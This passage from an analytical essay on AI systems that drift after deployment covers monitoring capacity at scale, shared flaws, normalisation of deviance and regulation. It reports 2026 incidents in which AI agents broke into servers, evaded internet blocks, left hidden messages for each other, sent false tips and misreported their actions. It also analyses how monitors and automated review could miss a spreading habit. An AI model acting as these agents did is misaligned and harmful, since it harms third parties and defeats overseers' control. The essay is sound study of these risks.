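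People can agree that machines could do great harm without settling this dispute, because living things often do harm without wanting anything. Müller and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, the photosynthetic bacteria that filled the ancient atmosphere with oxygen. The bacteria did not set out to destroy the organisms that could not live with oxygen, as The Brighter Side of News recounts in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes a similar danger from AI. Because AI shares resources with people, an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Boudry himself accepts that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to kill anyone.

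A system also doesn't need a body to cause harm. Müller and colleagues point out that people have exploitable weaknesses, such as an appetite for sugar, and that language models can already exploit the desire for affection and attention. A chatbot that drifted towards whatever kept people talking could harm lonely users even if it felt nothing towards them.

Boudry's point about idle models is true but not very reassuring, because people constantly give these models tasks. OpenAI's agents did nothing until they received a task, but within a week some of them were stealing data. No agent copied itself, and some ruined their own runs to help others, so a reader of Boudry's website overstated the case by describing this as self-preservation and replication. But the incident counts against the idea that a system without interests of its own will do only what its operator intended.

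Interests would matter more for how hard the harm is to stop. Harm is harder to stop when its source adapts to attempts to block it, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a new route to the internet after the company had blocked the old one. A difficult task was enough to make them do this, but a machine with the lasting drives Boudry describes might keep looking for ways around its operators after the task was over, and from one task to the next.

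### Parasites and loyal machines

Boudry gives two reasons for optimism even if some AI systems start to reproduce in the wild. Parasites almost never wipe out the populations they live on, and viruses often become less deadly over time. People could also use obedient AI systems to hunt down the ones that spread.

He gives no sources for the biological claims, and they are less comforting than they sound, because a parasite can do enormous damage without wiping out its hosts. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe and still left many others it could infect.

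A parasite that kills all its hosts has nowhere left to live, which helps explain why so few do it. The comparison with parasites is therefore most reassuring for machines that need people, as all present ones do. The self-sufficient machinery in Landry and Ellen's argument would not need people, just as cyanobacteria did not need the organisms they poisoned. Landry and Ellen even describe people as the parasites, because people hold the machines back for human benefit, and argue that selection would remove the controls that let them do this.

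Dependence does not guarantee restraint either. Locusts depend on plants, but a swarm can still strip a region bare. A locust that ate less would leave more food for the others and probably gain nothing itself. Similarly, a population of machines could ruin a power grid it depended on if each machine did better by using more electricity.

Hendrycks also supports using AI against AI, through a coalition of AI systems and people that would restrain any member that tried to seize power. He calls it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and thinks it may be the best defence against selfish machines. But he warns that it would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the systems joined forces against people. It would also have to keep people involved after the machines no longer needed them.

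Drift may also change the guards in the same way as the machines they are watching. METR's AI investigators, which shared a model with some of the Hugging Face attackers, tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Guards built on a different model, with no memory of earlier tasks, would be less likely to share a fault with the machines they watch. Any guards would need permission to enter other people's computers and shut programs down, which would make them dangerous if they drifted. Loyal machines look most promising against a few rogue machines among many sound ones. They would be much less useful against a habit that had already spread to most of the population, including the guards.

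### Local damage, lasting dependence and extinction

"Harm" can mean anything from a broken hip to the end of humanity, and these outcomes need very different premises:

| Outcome | What has to be true | What is not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage | Changed behaviour affects people or property before anyone corrects it | Self-replication, great intelligence, lasting goals |
| Lasting dependence | People lose the skills or equipment to manage without the machines | Drift, self-replication, any wish for power |
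| Extinction | The harm reaches people everywhere, and nobody can stop it or survive it | Any intention to kill |

Local damage requires the fewest things to go wrong. A heavy robot with a habit of pushing people aside can injure someone if its owner doesn't find out in time. The total damage could still be large. If each of 5,000 robots injured one person a year, about 14 people would be hurt every day. The evidence supports this level of harm far better than the others, because existing agents have already picked up harmful habits and broken into another company's servers.

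Lasting dependence can develop without drift, and could even develop faster, because people are more likely to rely on a machine that never goes wrong. Drift then makes the dependence dangerous. Suppose the county with the ambulance system needs a year to train new dispatchers. It expects 12 people to die in that year if it leaves the drifting system on, and 20 if it switches the system off at once. The county would be right to leave the system on, but 12 people would die from a known fault. It would have lost control in the sense used here, even though the off switch works.

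Extinction would require much more, and it might happen in several ways. In Landry and Ellen's version, the machines must be able to mine, manufacture and repair everything they need. Machines that relied on human power-station workers would stop soon after those workers died, so people elsewhere might survive. In Hendrycks's version, the machines must be selfish and more intelligent than people, and people must have lost the ability to restrain them. Current experiments on drift have not shown machines meeting either set of conditions.

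War is a third possibility. Autonomous military systems could kill everyone without being self-sufficient or more intelligent than people, but only if they controlled powerful enough weapons. Drift could trigger the use of those weapons, but so could a false alarm or a deliberate order. A single drifting system with the authority to launch them might be enough, even if every other machine still behaved as its makers had approved.

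## Why large numbers make control harder

The owner of one drifting system can watch it, retest it and switch it off. Step 5 of the argument is that this stops working with thousands of systems, because people cannot correct enough of them in time. The classic reason for this claim comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and leading thinker in cybernetics.

### Requisite variety

Under the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that need different responses. Suppose the delivery firm's control room faces eight kinds of trouble, such as a flat battery, a blocked pavement and a robot that pushes pedestrians, and each needs its own remedy. If the staff have only four remedies, they must use at least one for two kinds of trouble, and it will be wrong for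 one of them.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as a formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcomes that matter to the controller. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response, as a rubber bumper absorbs a gentle collision. The subtraction works if variety is measured in logarithms. Eight kinds of disturbance make 3 bits (2³ = 8) and four responses make 2 bits, so without buffering at least 1 bit remains, which means the firm will get at least two different outcomes when it wanted only one.

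Drift increases V(D) because robots can develop faults that were not on the list when the staff trained. Having more agents also increases it. If each of 30,000 agents is either normal or has drifted in one of three ways, the population can be in 4³⁰⁰⁰⁰ different conditions, a variety of 60,000 bits.

As long as the agents do not affect one another, the operator needs only four responses and has to apply the right one to each agent. The difficulty is then having enough capacity to do so. Chin and colleagues count this as part of variety, in which they include the size and frequency of disturbances. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot control a room, however powerful the heater. If the agents do affect one another, the right response to one may depend on the condition of the others, and four responses may no longer be enough.

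Under the law, an operator who is willing to switch everything off needs very little variety, because that single response ends almost any trouble the agents are still causing. Operators who want to correct faults while the agents keep working, as most firms do, need much more. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will actually do, its effective variety. OpenAI's off switch added only to its intrinsic variety on 27 June 2026, when it could have stopped its hacking test but its responders advised that the run could continue.

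Operators can also reduce the demand by limiting the agents. An agent with five approved tools can go wrong in fewer ways than one that writes its own. Chin and colleagues point out that such limits also make an agent less able to deal with obstacles.

### Thirty thousand agents

In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic has not published a rate of serious lapses, so take an invented one. Each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of doing something like deleting data without permission. A single agent would go 27 years between lapses on average, but 30,000 agents would have about three lapses a day. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is:

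1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Somebody has to find those three lapses. If each agent takes 100 actions a day, the population takes 3 million. A monitor that raises one false alarm per 1,000 actions would raise 3,000 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, a day's work for about 31 people.

Even if the monitor catches every lapse, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Each reviewer would see a real one roughly every ten working days and could easily start closing alarms without reading them properly. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to produce only one false alarm per million actions while still catching every lapse.

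Having too few reviewers also causes delay. A firm that gets 3,000 alarms a day but has staff to review only 2,000 falls behind by 1,000 every day. After a month it has 30,000 unread alarms, and a new one waits about 15 days to be read. Even with an accurate monitor and a working off switch, the firm could learn of a lapse two weeks late.

Anthropic's own figures differ greatly from these assumptions. Its monitors analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If these all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 1,100 decisions a day, rather than the assumed 100. But the monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked only one in 47,000, or about 690 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing these blocks would take about 57 hours a day.

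A second monitor examines records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags one or two cases per 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is close to the hypothetical false-alarm rate, although one record may cover many actions and some of the flags may be correct. Mint reports roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. These go to further automated review, and only about 50 a week reach a person.

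This arrangement makes the workload manageable, but people see only the cases that the automated review ranks highest. If a bad habit spread and real lapses rose from 21 to 2,100 a week, but people still received 50 cases a week, their workload would not change. The number of flagged transcripts would rise by only about 2 per cent, which could pass for ordinary variation. Somebody would have to track particular kinds of lapse over time to notice the change.

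All these figures come from Anthropic. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices. A low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient.

Ordinary supervision of large numbers of agents is already difficult. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. The non-technical employees could still read everything if they had to, but most firms would not pay for the time.

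More alarms do not always give operators more information. The control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had about 2,000 alarms when a reactor partly melted down in 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts that the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and 2 hours 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. The number of alarms was only part of the problem, because a repair tag hid one indicator and another had failed.

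### Copies that fail together

The 95 per cent figure assumes that each agent lapses independently of the others. But the agents may all have the same flaw. If the condition that triggers it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising on any day, and affects every agent when it does, the average number of lapses stays the same but almost everything else changes:

| | Independent lapses | One shared flaw |
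|---|---|---|
| Average lapses per day | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of any lapse on a given day | 95% | 0.01% |
| Average time between days with a lapse | About a day | 27 years |
| Lapses on such a day | Usually 1 to 6 | 30,000 |

When agents lapse independently, the operator soon learns how common lapses are and gets plenty of practice in dealing with them. But if the lapses come from a shared flaw, there is a 96 per cent chance of a whole year without one. A clean record is then very weak evidence that the agents are safe, and the staff will have no experience of dealing with lapses when the flaw first causes them.

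Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, speed and range, and on how long the correction takes. A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical one, so Scharre argues that armed forces should consider the combined damage potential of all the weapons of that type in use at once. The worst outcome he describes is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

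He compares two existing weapons that destroy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys itself with its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and selects the radar itself. Each can hit only one target. Suppose an army launches one HARM or one Harpy every five minutes, a flaw makes the weapons mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, and the commander stops launching at the first error. If the weapons are HARMs, no others are in the air by then. If they are Harpies, there may be about 30, and the commander may be unable to recall them.

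Scharre's best example of a shared flaw is from the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific. Eight of the American aircraft crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down, which nearly caused the loss of the aircraft. Testing had not revealed the fault. Scharre's source is a retired general's remarks on CNN, so the details deserve some caution. The case illustrates how one untested condition can disable every copy of a design on the same day, although these aircraft had pilots, their software chose no targets, and they had not drifted.

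Scharre thinks people are less likely to fail this way because they differ from one another. A soldier may fire on his own side, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. This is mostly right, although a wrong map or a bad order can mislead a whole army. Even then, some soldiers will probably notice something odd and ask about it.

His argument does not require drift, and he wrote when, by his account, autonomous weapons generally did not exist. Drift could make a mass failure more or less likely. Weapons that each learned separately would become less alike, so one condition would be less likely to make them all fail, but their operators would need more kinds of response. Weapons that pooled what they learned would stay alike, and a flaw acquired long after the last inspection could reach every one of them. Uniform systems are also the easiest to repair,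 because one correction works for all of them.

### Systems that interact

Thirty thousand agents form about 450 million pairs, and testing agents one at a time covers none of them. In two well-known cases, much simpler programs each followed their own rules and together produced results that nobody had intended.

Volunteers on Wikipedia run programs called bots, which repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) examined the bots' first ten years on 13 language editions. On the English edition, a bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, whereas a human editor undid other people's about three times. Some pairs of bots reversed each other's changes for years.

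Bots make far more edits than people, which accounts for some of the difference. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the records later in 2017 and concluded that most of the reversals were routine maintenance. For example, after somebody renamed a page, one bot might update a link that another bot had correctly set to the old name. Real conflicts between bots seem to have been uncommon, and the harm was mostly wasted effort.

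The second case did much more damage. On 6 May 2010, American share prices had already fallen by about 4 per cent when they dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated this "flash crash". In their account, a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a large investor played a central role. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

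Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. If each contract it sold led to 12 trades in the next minute, it would sell another 1.08 contracts (12 × 0.09), and its sales would keep growing. With 11 trades per contract, the figure would be 0.99, and its sales would gradually shrink. A small change in how the other programs behaved could therefore turn an orderly sale into a crash.

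Economists have disputed how much that one order mattered, and a British trader who placed deceptive orders that day later pleaded guilty to fraud. The point about feedback between programs does not depend on who was most to blame.

The bots and the trading programs did what their owners had written them to do, so neither case involved drift. Drift would make such interactions harder to manage, because it changes the programs after anyone has tested them together. Two agents that worked well together in March may not in June, even if only one has drifted.

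### Advantages of large numbers

Large numbers can also make control easier. If a single agent's daily chance of a lapse doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, nobody would notice for decades. With 30,000 agents, the same change would raise the weekly total from about 21 to about 42, which would be very hard to attribute to chance if the lapses were independent. An operator who counts lapses properly can therefore detect a slight drift much sooner in a large population than in a small one, though counting doesn't help with lapses that the monitor misses.

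**Diversity** protects a population against shared flaws. If half the 30,000 agents run on one company's model and half on another's, a flaw in one model affects only 15,000 of them. This works if the other model doesn't have the same flaw. Two models that read a shared memory could both learn the same bad habit from it, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. The operator also has to test and repair two kinds of agent, so diversity increases the variety of responses the operator needs under Ashby's law.

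**Mutual checking** lets the number of inspectors grow with the population. If 3,000 of the agents only checked the rest, each would have just nine others to watch. The benefit depends on whether the checkers miss different things. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites a retrospective analysis which found that one check on Anthropic's software would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Three independent checks of that quality would let about 30 per cent of the bugs through (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Three copies of the same check might all miss the same bugs, in which case about 67 per cent would still get through.

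Checking also works better for single acts, such as deleting a folder without permission, than for slow changes, because the checkers may drift along with the other systems unless someone gives them the original baseline to compare against.

**Staged release** means giving a new version to a small group first. If one F-22 had crossed the date line before the others, the fault would have endangered one aircraft instead of eight. In a trial group of 300 agents, a fault that affects one agent in 100 each day has a 95 per cent chance of appearing on the first day. The trial is much more likely to miss rare faults. One that affects one agent in 10,000 each day has only about a 19 per cent chance of appearing in the group within a week.

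A short trial also misses drift that takes longer than the trial. The customer service agent that learned to favour refunds behaved well for its first 50 conversations and would have passed a test that ended at 40. The operator could instead ensure that the trial agents always have a month more experience than the others. If the trial agents started to drift, the operator would have about a month to act, provided that the other agents learned at a similar pace from similar work.

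An operator can stop one batch of systems only if there are many systems to divide. An operator who splits 30,000 agents into 30 batches loses about 3 per cent of their work by stopping one batch, and a manager will probably do this more readily than switch off everything. A county with a single ambulance system doesn't have this option. Stopping one batch also requires that the remaining agents can take over the work and that the operator knows which batch is at fault.

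The batches also have to be separate from one another. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a shared software store in July 2026, so stopping one batch would have left its messages there for the rest to read. When a problem has already spread throughout a system, stopping everything works better than stopping selected parts. In the flash crash, nobody had to find out which program was responsible. The futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which was enough to stop futures prices from falling and let them begin to recover.

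## Why institutions might ignore drift

Step 6 of the argument is that companies, armed forces and governments will notice the drift, or could notice it, and still keep the systems running. During the flash crash, the exchange's computers paused trading automatically. Few autonomous systems have a safeguard like this, so a person usually has to decide to stop them when they drift.

### Turning a blind eye

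An institution ignores drift when it has signs of the change and chooses not to look further or not to act. Inaction alone does not prove this. Suppose the delivery firm receives 40 complaints in a month about robots pushing through queues, and the robots keep doing it. If the complaints went to an address that nobody reads, the managers are ignorant of the problem. If they read the complaints but nobody can work out how to retrain the robots, they are unable to act. If they investigate, find that a few people were bruised, and record why they are leaving the robots running until a repair is ready in June, they have made a reasoned decision to accept a risk, though their reasons may be poor. They are ignoring the drift if they cancel the investigation because it might force a recall.

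American law has a narrower version of this idea. The Supreme Court held in 2011, in a patent case about deep fryers, that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The definition used here also covers managers who know about the pushing and do nothing.

An institution can be unable to monitor drift because of an earlier choice, such as deciding to hire nobody to watch the robots. But some institutions do lack the resources. In September 2026, a witness from the security firm Dragos told a Senate hearing that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

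### Normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber rings should have formed a seal. Engineers had first found a damaged ring after a flight in November 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had landed safely, and tests suggested that even a more deeply eroded ring would hold. NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, therefore classed the damage as an acceptable risk. As more shuttles came back safely with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol accepted more damage. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them after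 NASA officials objected.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews and sincerely believed that the shuttle could fly. Their standard had shifted so far that they no longer saw the damage as a danger. Normalisation therefore differs somewhat from knowingly ignoring a problem, and threatening managers with punishment may do little to prevent it.

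A good safety record is even less reliable when the system drifts. Suppose the delivery robots push gently through 10,000 queues without hurting anyone, and the managers conclude that pushing is safe. The robots are still learning, so they may be pushing harder by the time anyone cites this record. The shuttle's record was misleading in a similar way, since Challenger's last launch was much colder than any earlier shuttle launch.

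Normalisation may also explain why OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue in June 2026 after they found the agents' message board. If staff had come to see such boards as odd but harmless, the decision may have seemed routine, though this is hard to tell from outside. Senator Josh Hawley later called the continued testing "reckless", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

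### The usefulness of not knowing

In *The Unknowers* (2019), the sociologist Linsey McGoey studies "strategic ignorance", in which people benefit from not knowing something or from being able to claim they didn't know. Firms can benefit from ignorance because managers who have read a report of a danger may have to recall the product or explain to a court why they didn't.

A hypothetical firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its fleet has drifted dangerously. A thorough test costs $1 million, and if it finds the danger, the firm must pay $50 million for a recall. If the firm does not test and the fleet is dangerous, people suffer $80 million of harm. The firm expects to pay only $30 million of this, because its lawyers can argue that it did not know.

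Not testing saves the firm $5 million on average, because testing costs it $11 million (1 + 0.2 × 50) and not testing costs it $6 million (0.2 × 30). Not testing is worse for society as a whole, because the expected harm is $16 million (0.2 × 80). If the firm had to pay for all the harm whether or not it had known, its expected cost without testing would also be $16 million, and it would do better to test.

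A firm could stay ignorant of drift without cancelling any tests, by not recording how its agents change their own memories and tools. This strategic ignorance can be very hard to prove, because an engineer might support the same choice only to save storage.

### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

A firm that sees the danger may still think that stopping would only help its rivals. Governments reason the same way about each other. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said of the United States, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, asking why China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents loose in its own economy.

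The disagreement matters because it affects what could stop the race. If each side would rather continue whatever the other does, only an outside authority can stop them. If each would pause once it was sure that its rival would too, they need a way to check. By Gallego's argument, the United States and China may be in the second situation, at least over agents that nobody can control.

Competition can weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dangerous AI capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace,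 which could make the world less safe.

That could well be true, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic announced the change and argued for it, so it did not ignore the problem, but it did give up a rule that would have forced a decision at a point chosen in advance.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the supporters meant it, these companies are also in the second kind of race. But a joint slowdown requires them to check on one another, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,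 argues that the science is not ready for this. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to prove wrong, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control.

### Responsibility for what a machine has learned

People are more likely to correct a fault if they will be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary lift meets both conditions. But if a machine keeps learning after its release, neither its maker nor its operator determines what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be blamed for some of the things the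 machines do.

In the delivery firm, the engineers can say they only wrote a rule for saving quick routes, and the managers can say they approved a robot that stopped for pedestrians. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in medicine. A diagnostic program's performance can change after its approval, doctors may not know why it fails, and control is divided among developers, vendors, hospitals and regulators.

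The gap is narrower than Matthias's conclusion suggests. Even if nobody could have foreseen the pushing, a firm that releases learning robots can foresee that they will learn something, so it is to blame if it doesn't watch them. The law can also make a company pay without finding anyone at fault, which is called strict liability. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that criminal laws which depend on human intent are hard to apply to autonomous systems. He recommended strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. In the invented example, strict liability would make testing worthwhile.

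Strict liability works less well for a large population of agents. If one firm's agents pick up a habit from another firm's and then hurt somebody, a court would have to decide which firm caused the injury, perhaps without records of how the habit spread. A firm also can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of liability would give it too little reason to guard against a disaster of that size.

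### Change without a decision point

An institution may never be forced to decide what to do about slow change. Suppose the office's file system asks before deleting in 98 of 100 tests at release and in one fewer each month. A manager who compares each month with the one before always sees a gap of one, which could easily be chance, yet after 18 months the system asks in only 80 tests. If the manager instead compared each result with the one at release, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance by the seventh month (98 against 91, z ≈ 2.2). A rule written at release to suspend the system below 90 would take effect in the ninth month.

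A threshold helps only if people can agree on whether a system has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. It also estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a hypothetical rule required action once the pace of progress had doubled, the company and its critics could both cite this estimate while disagreeing about whether the rule applied.

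These figures concern growing ability rather than drift, but a firm that measured drift would have the same difficulty. The firm could deal with this by deciding in advance how to treat uncertain results, for example by acting as soon as the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent with a task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

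| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Also Services Australia, which runs the portal, once its staff had read OpenAI's email |

OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of old evaluation and training runs. It emailed a report to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

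OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach during the first period, although it might have known sooner if it had monitored these runs as they happened. The last period was due partly to the government's slowness and partly to OpenAI's choice of inbox. The 29 days in between are the hardest to excuse. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical staff.

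The second reason explains the inbox but not the delay. The first would be a good reason not to publish an unfinished account, but Services Australia only needed to know that strangers could make its server carry out instructions. The flaw stayed on the server for 29 days while OpenAI knew about it. Kwon called the response "not good enough" and said that OpenAI would now notify those affected even with partial information.

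By the definition above, OpenAI had more than signs and chose not to act promptly. However, it ran the search and reported the breach before anyone asked, and Kwon agreed that the breach might not otherwise have come to light. The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations. When it found another breach, in New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so the case is better evidence of how a company treats warning signs than of drift.

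A second case looks more like concealment. OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which researchers took as evidence that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters reporting in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency around unintended AI*. OpenAI discussed it publicly only after Reuters had published the story, and then said that it and others needed to be more transparent.

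### Pauses and a shelved release

Other decisions in 2026 count against the claim that companies will not act. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, to improve safety after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's slowdown included a two-week pause in August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most powerful models until it had better precautions. Stopping the run within hours was a great improvement on July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack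 on Hugging Face. It was still slower than the company's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, if that rule applied here.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes exceeded its authorised tasks without asking and did not accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and spoke of a trade-off. The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would presumably have liked, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

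This is good evidence that a company can turn down a commercial opportunity for the sake of safety, but weaker evidence that it would act on drift in a system already in use. A company must decide on a planned release by a certain date, and OpenAI could compare the new model with the old one before any customer depended on it. When a released system changes a little every week, the company has no deadline for deciding whether to act, and stopping the system interrupts customers' work.

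OpenAI also made all these decisions after a public scandal, while Congress and the press were watching it closely. It may have made them anyway, but if it needed the scrutiny to make them, its caution may not last once public attention moves elsewhere.

### Voluntary disclosure

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic started reviewing records of its own evaluations. In October it disclosed that its agents had interfered with American federal, state and local government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. One model, told to practise tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, but the police system treated it as spam. Another obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa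 applications, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

Anthropic considers these cases less serious than its earlier ones and said that they had very little real effect. It notified the agencies involved, stopped running some evaluations on the live internet and restricted its models' web tools. A company intent on ignoring its failures would probably not have taken these steps. But the police had already announced the false tip, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents the companies have not disclosed. The Trump administration then told AI companies to notify those affected and fix such incidents.

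Other promises remain voluntary. In September several companies signed a White House safety pledge that President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the companies could choose to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Anthropic's decision to abandon its pause pledge supports his point.

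### Four sets of rules for systems that change

Regulators have known for years that some products change after approval. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one for hiring staff, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must do so again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count.

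The definition does not require a person to have made the change, so it can cover drift. But the provider has to notice the drift before it can reassess the system, so the Act also requires monitoring after sale, which must include interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". Of the four sets of rules, this comes closest to covering a population of systems, but each provider monitors only its own product. The Act also excludes military systems and most research and testing before release. The agent entered the Medicare portal before release. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

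A related European law on product liability gives firms a reason not to rely on strategic ignorance. According to Lee and colleagues, manufacturers may face strict liability if their records are too poor for a court to establish how a failure happened. A developer that kept no record of what its system had learned would therefore be more exposed to liability.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI submit a "predetermined change control plan". The maker states which parts of the program will change, how it will make and test the changes, and what effects they may have. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan would make clear whether the office system had permission to stop asking about screenshots. But Lee and colleagues point out that it provides less structure for unplanned changes, which are the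 most likely to cause harm.

In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals. The guidance therefore covers all copies of one product, but not how different companies' products affect one another. Lee and colleagues think South Korea's national health insurance data could let regulators check how a program performs across the country. Drift too slight to notice in one hospital might then be visible in the combined figures.

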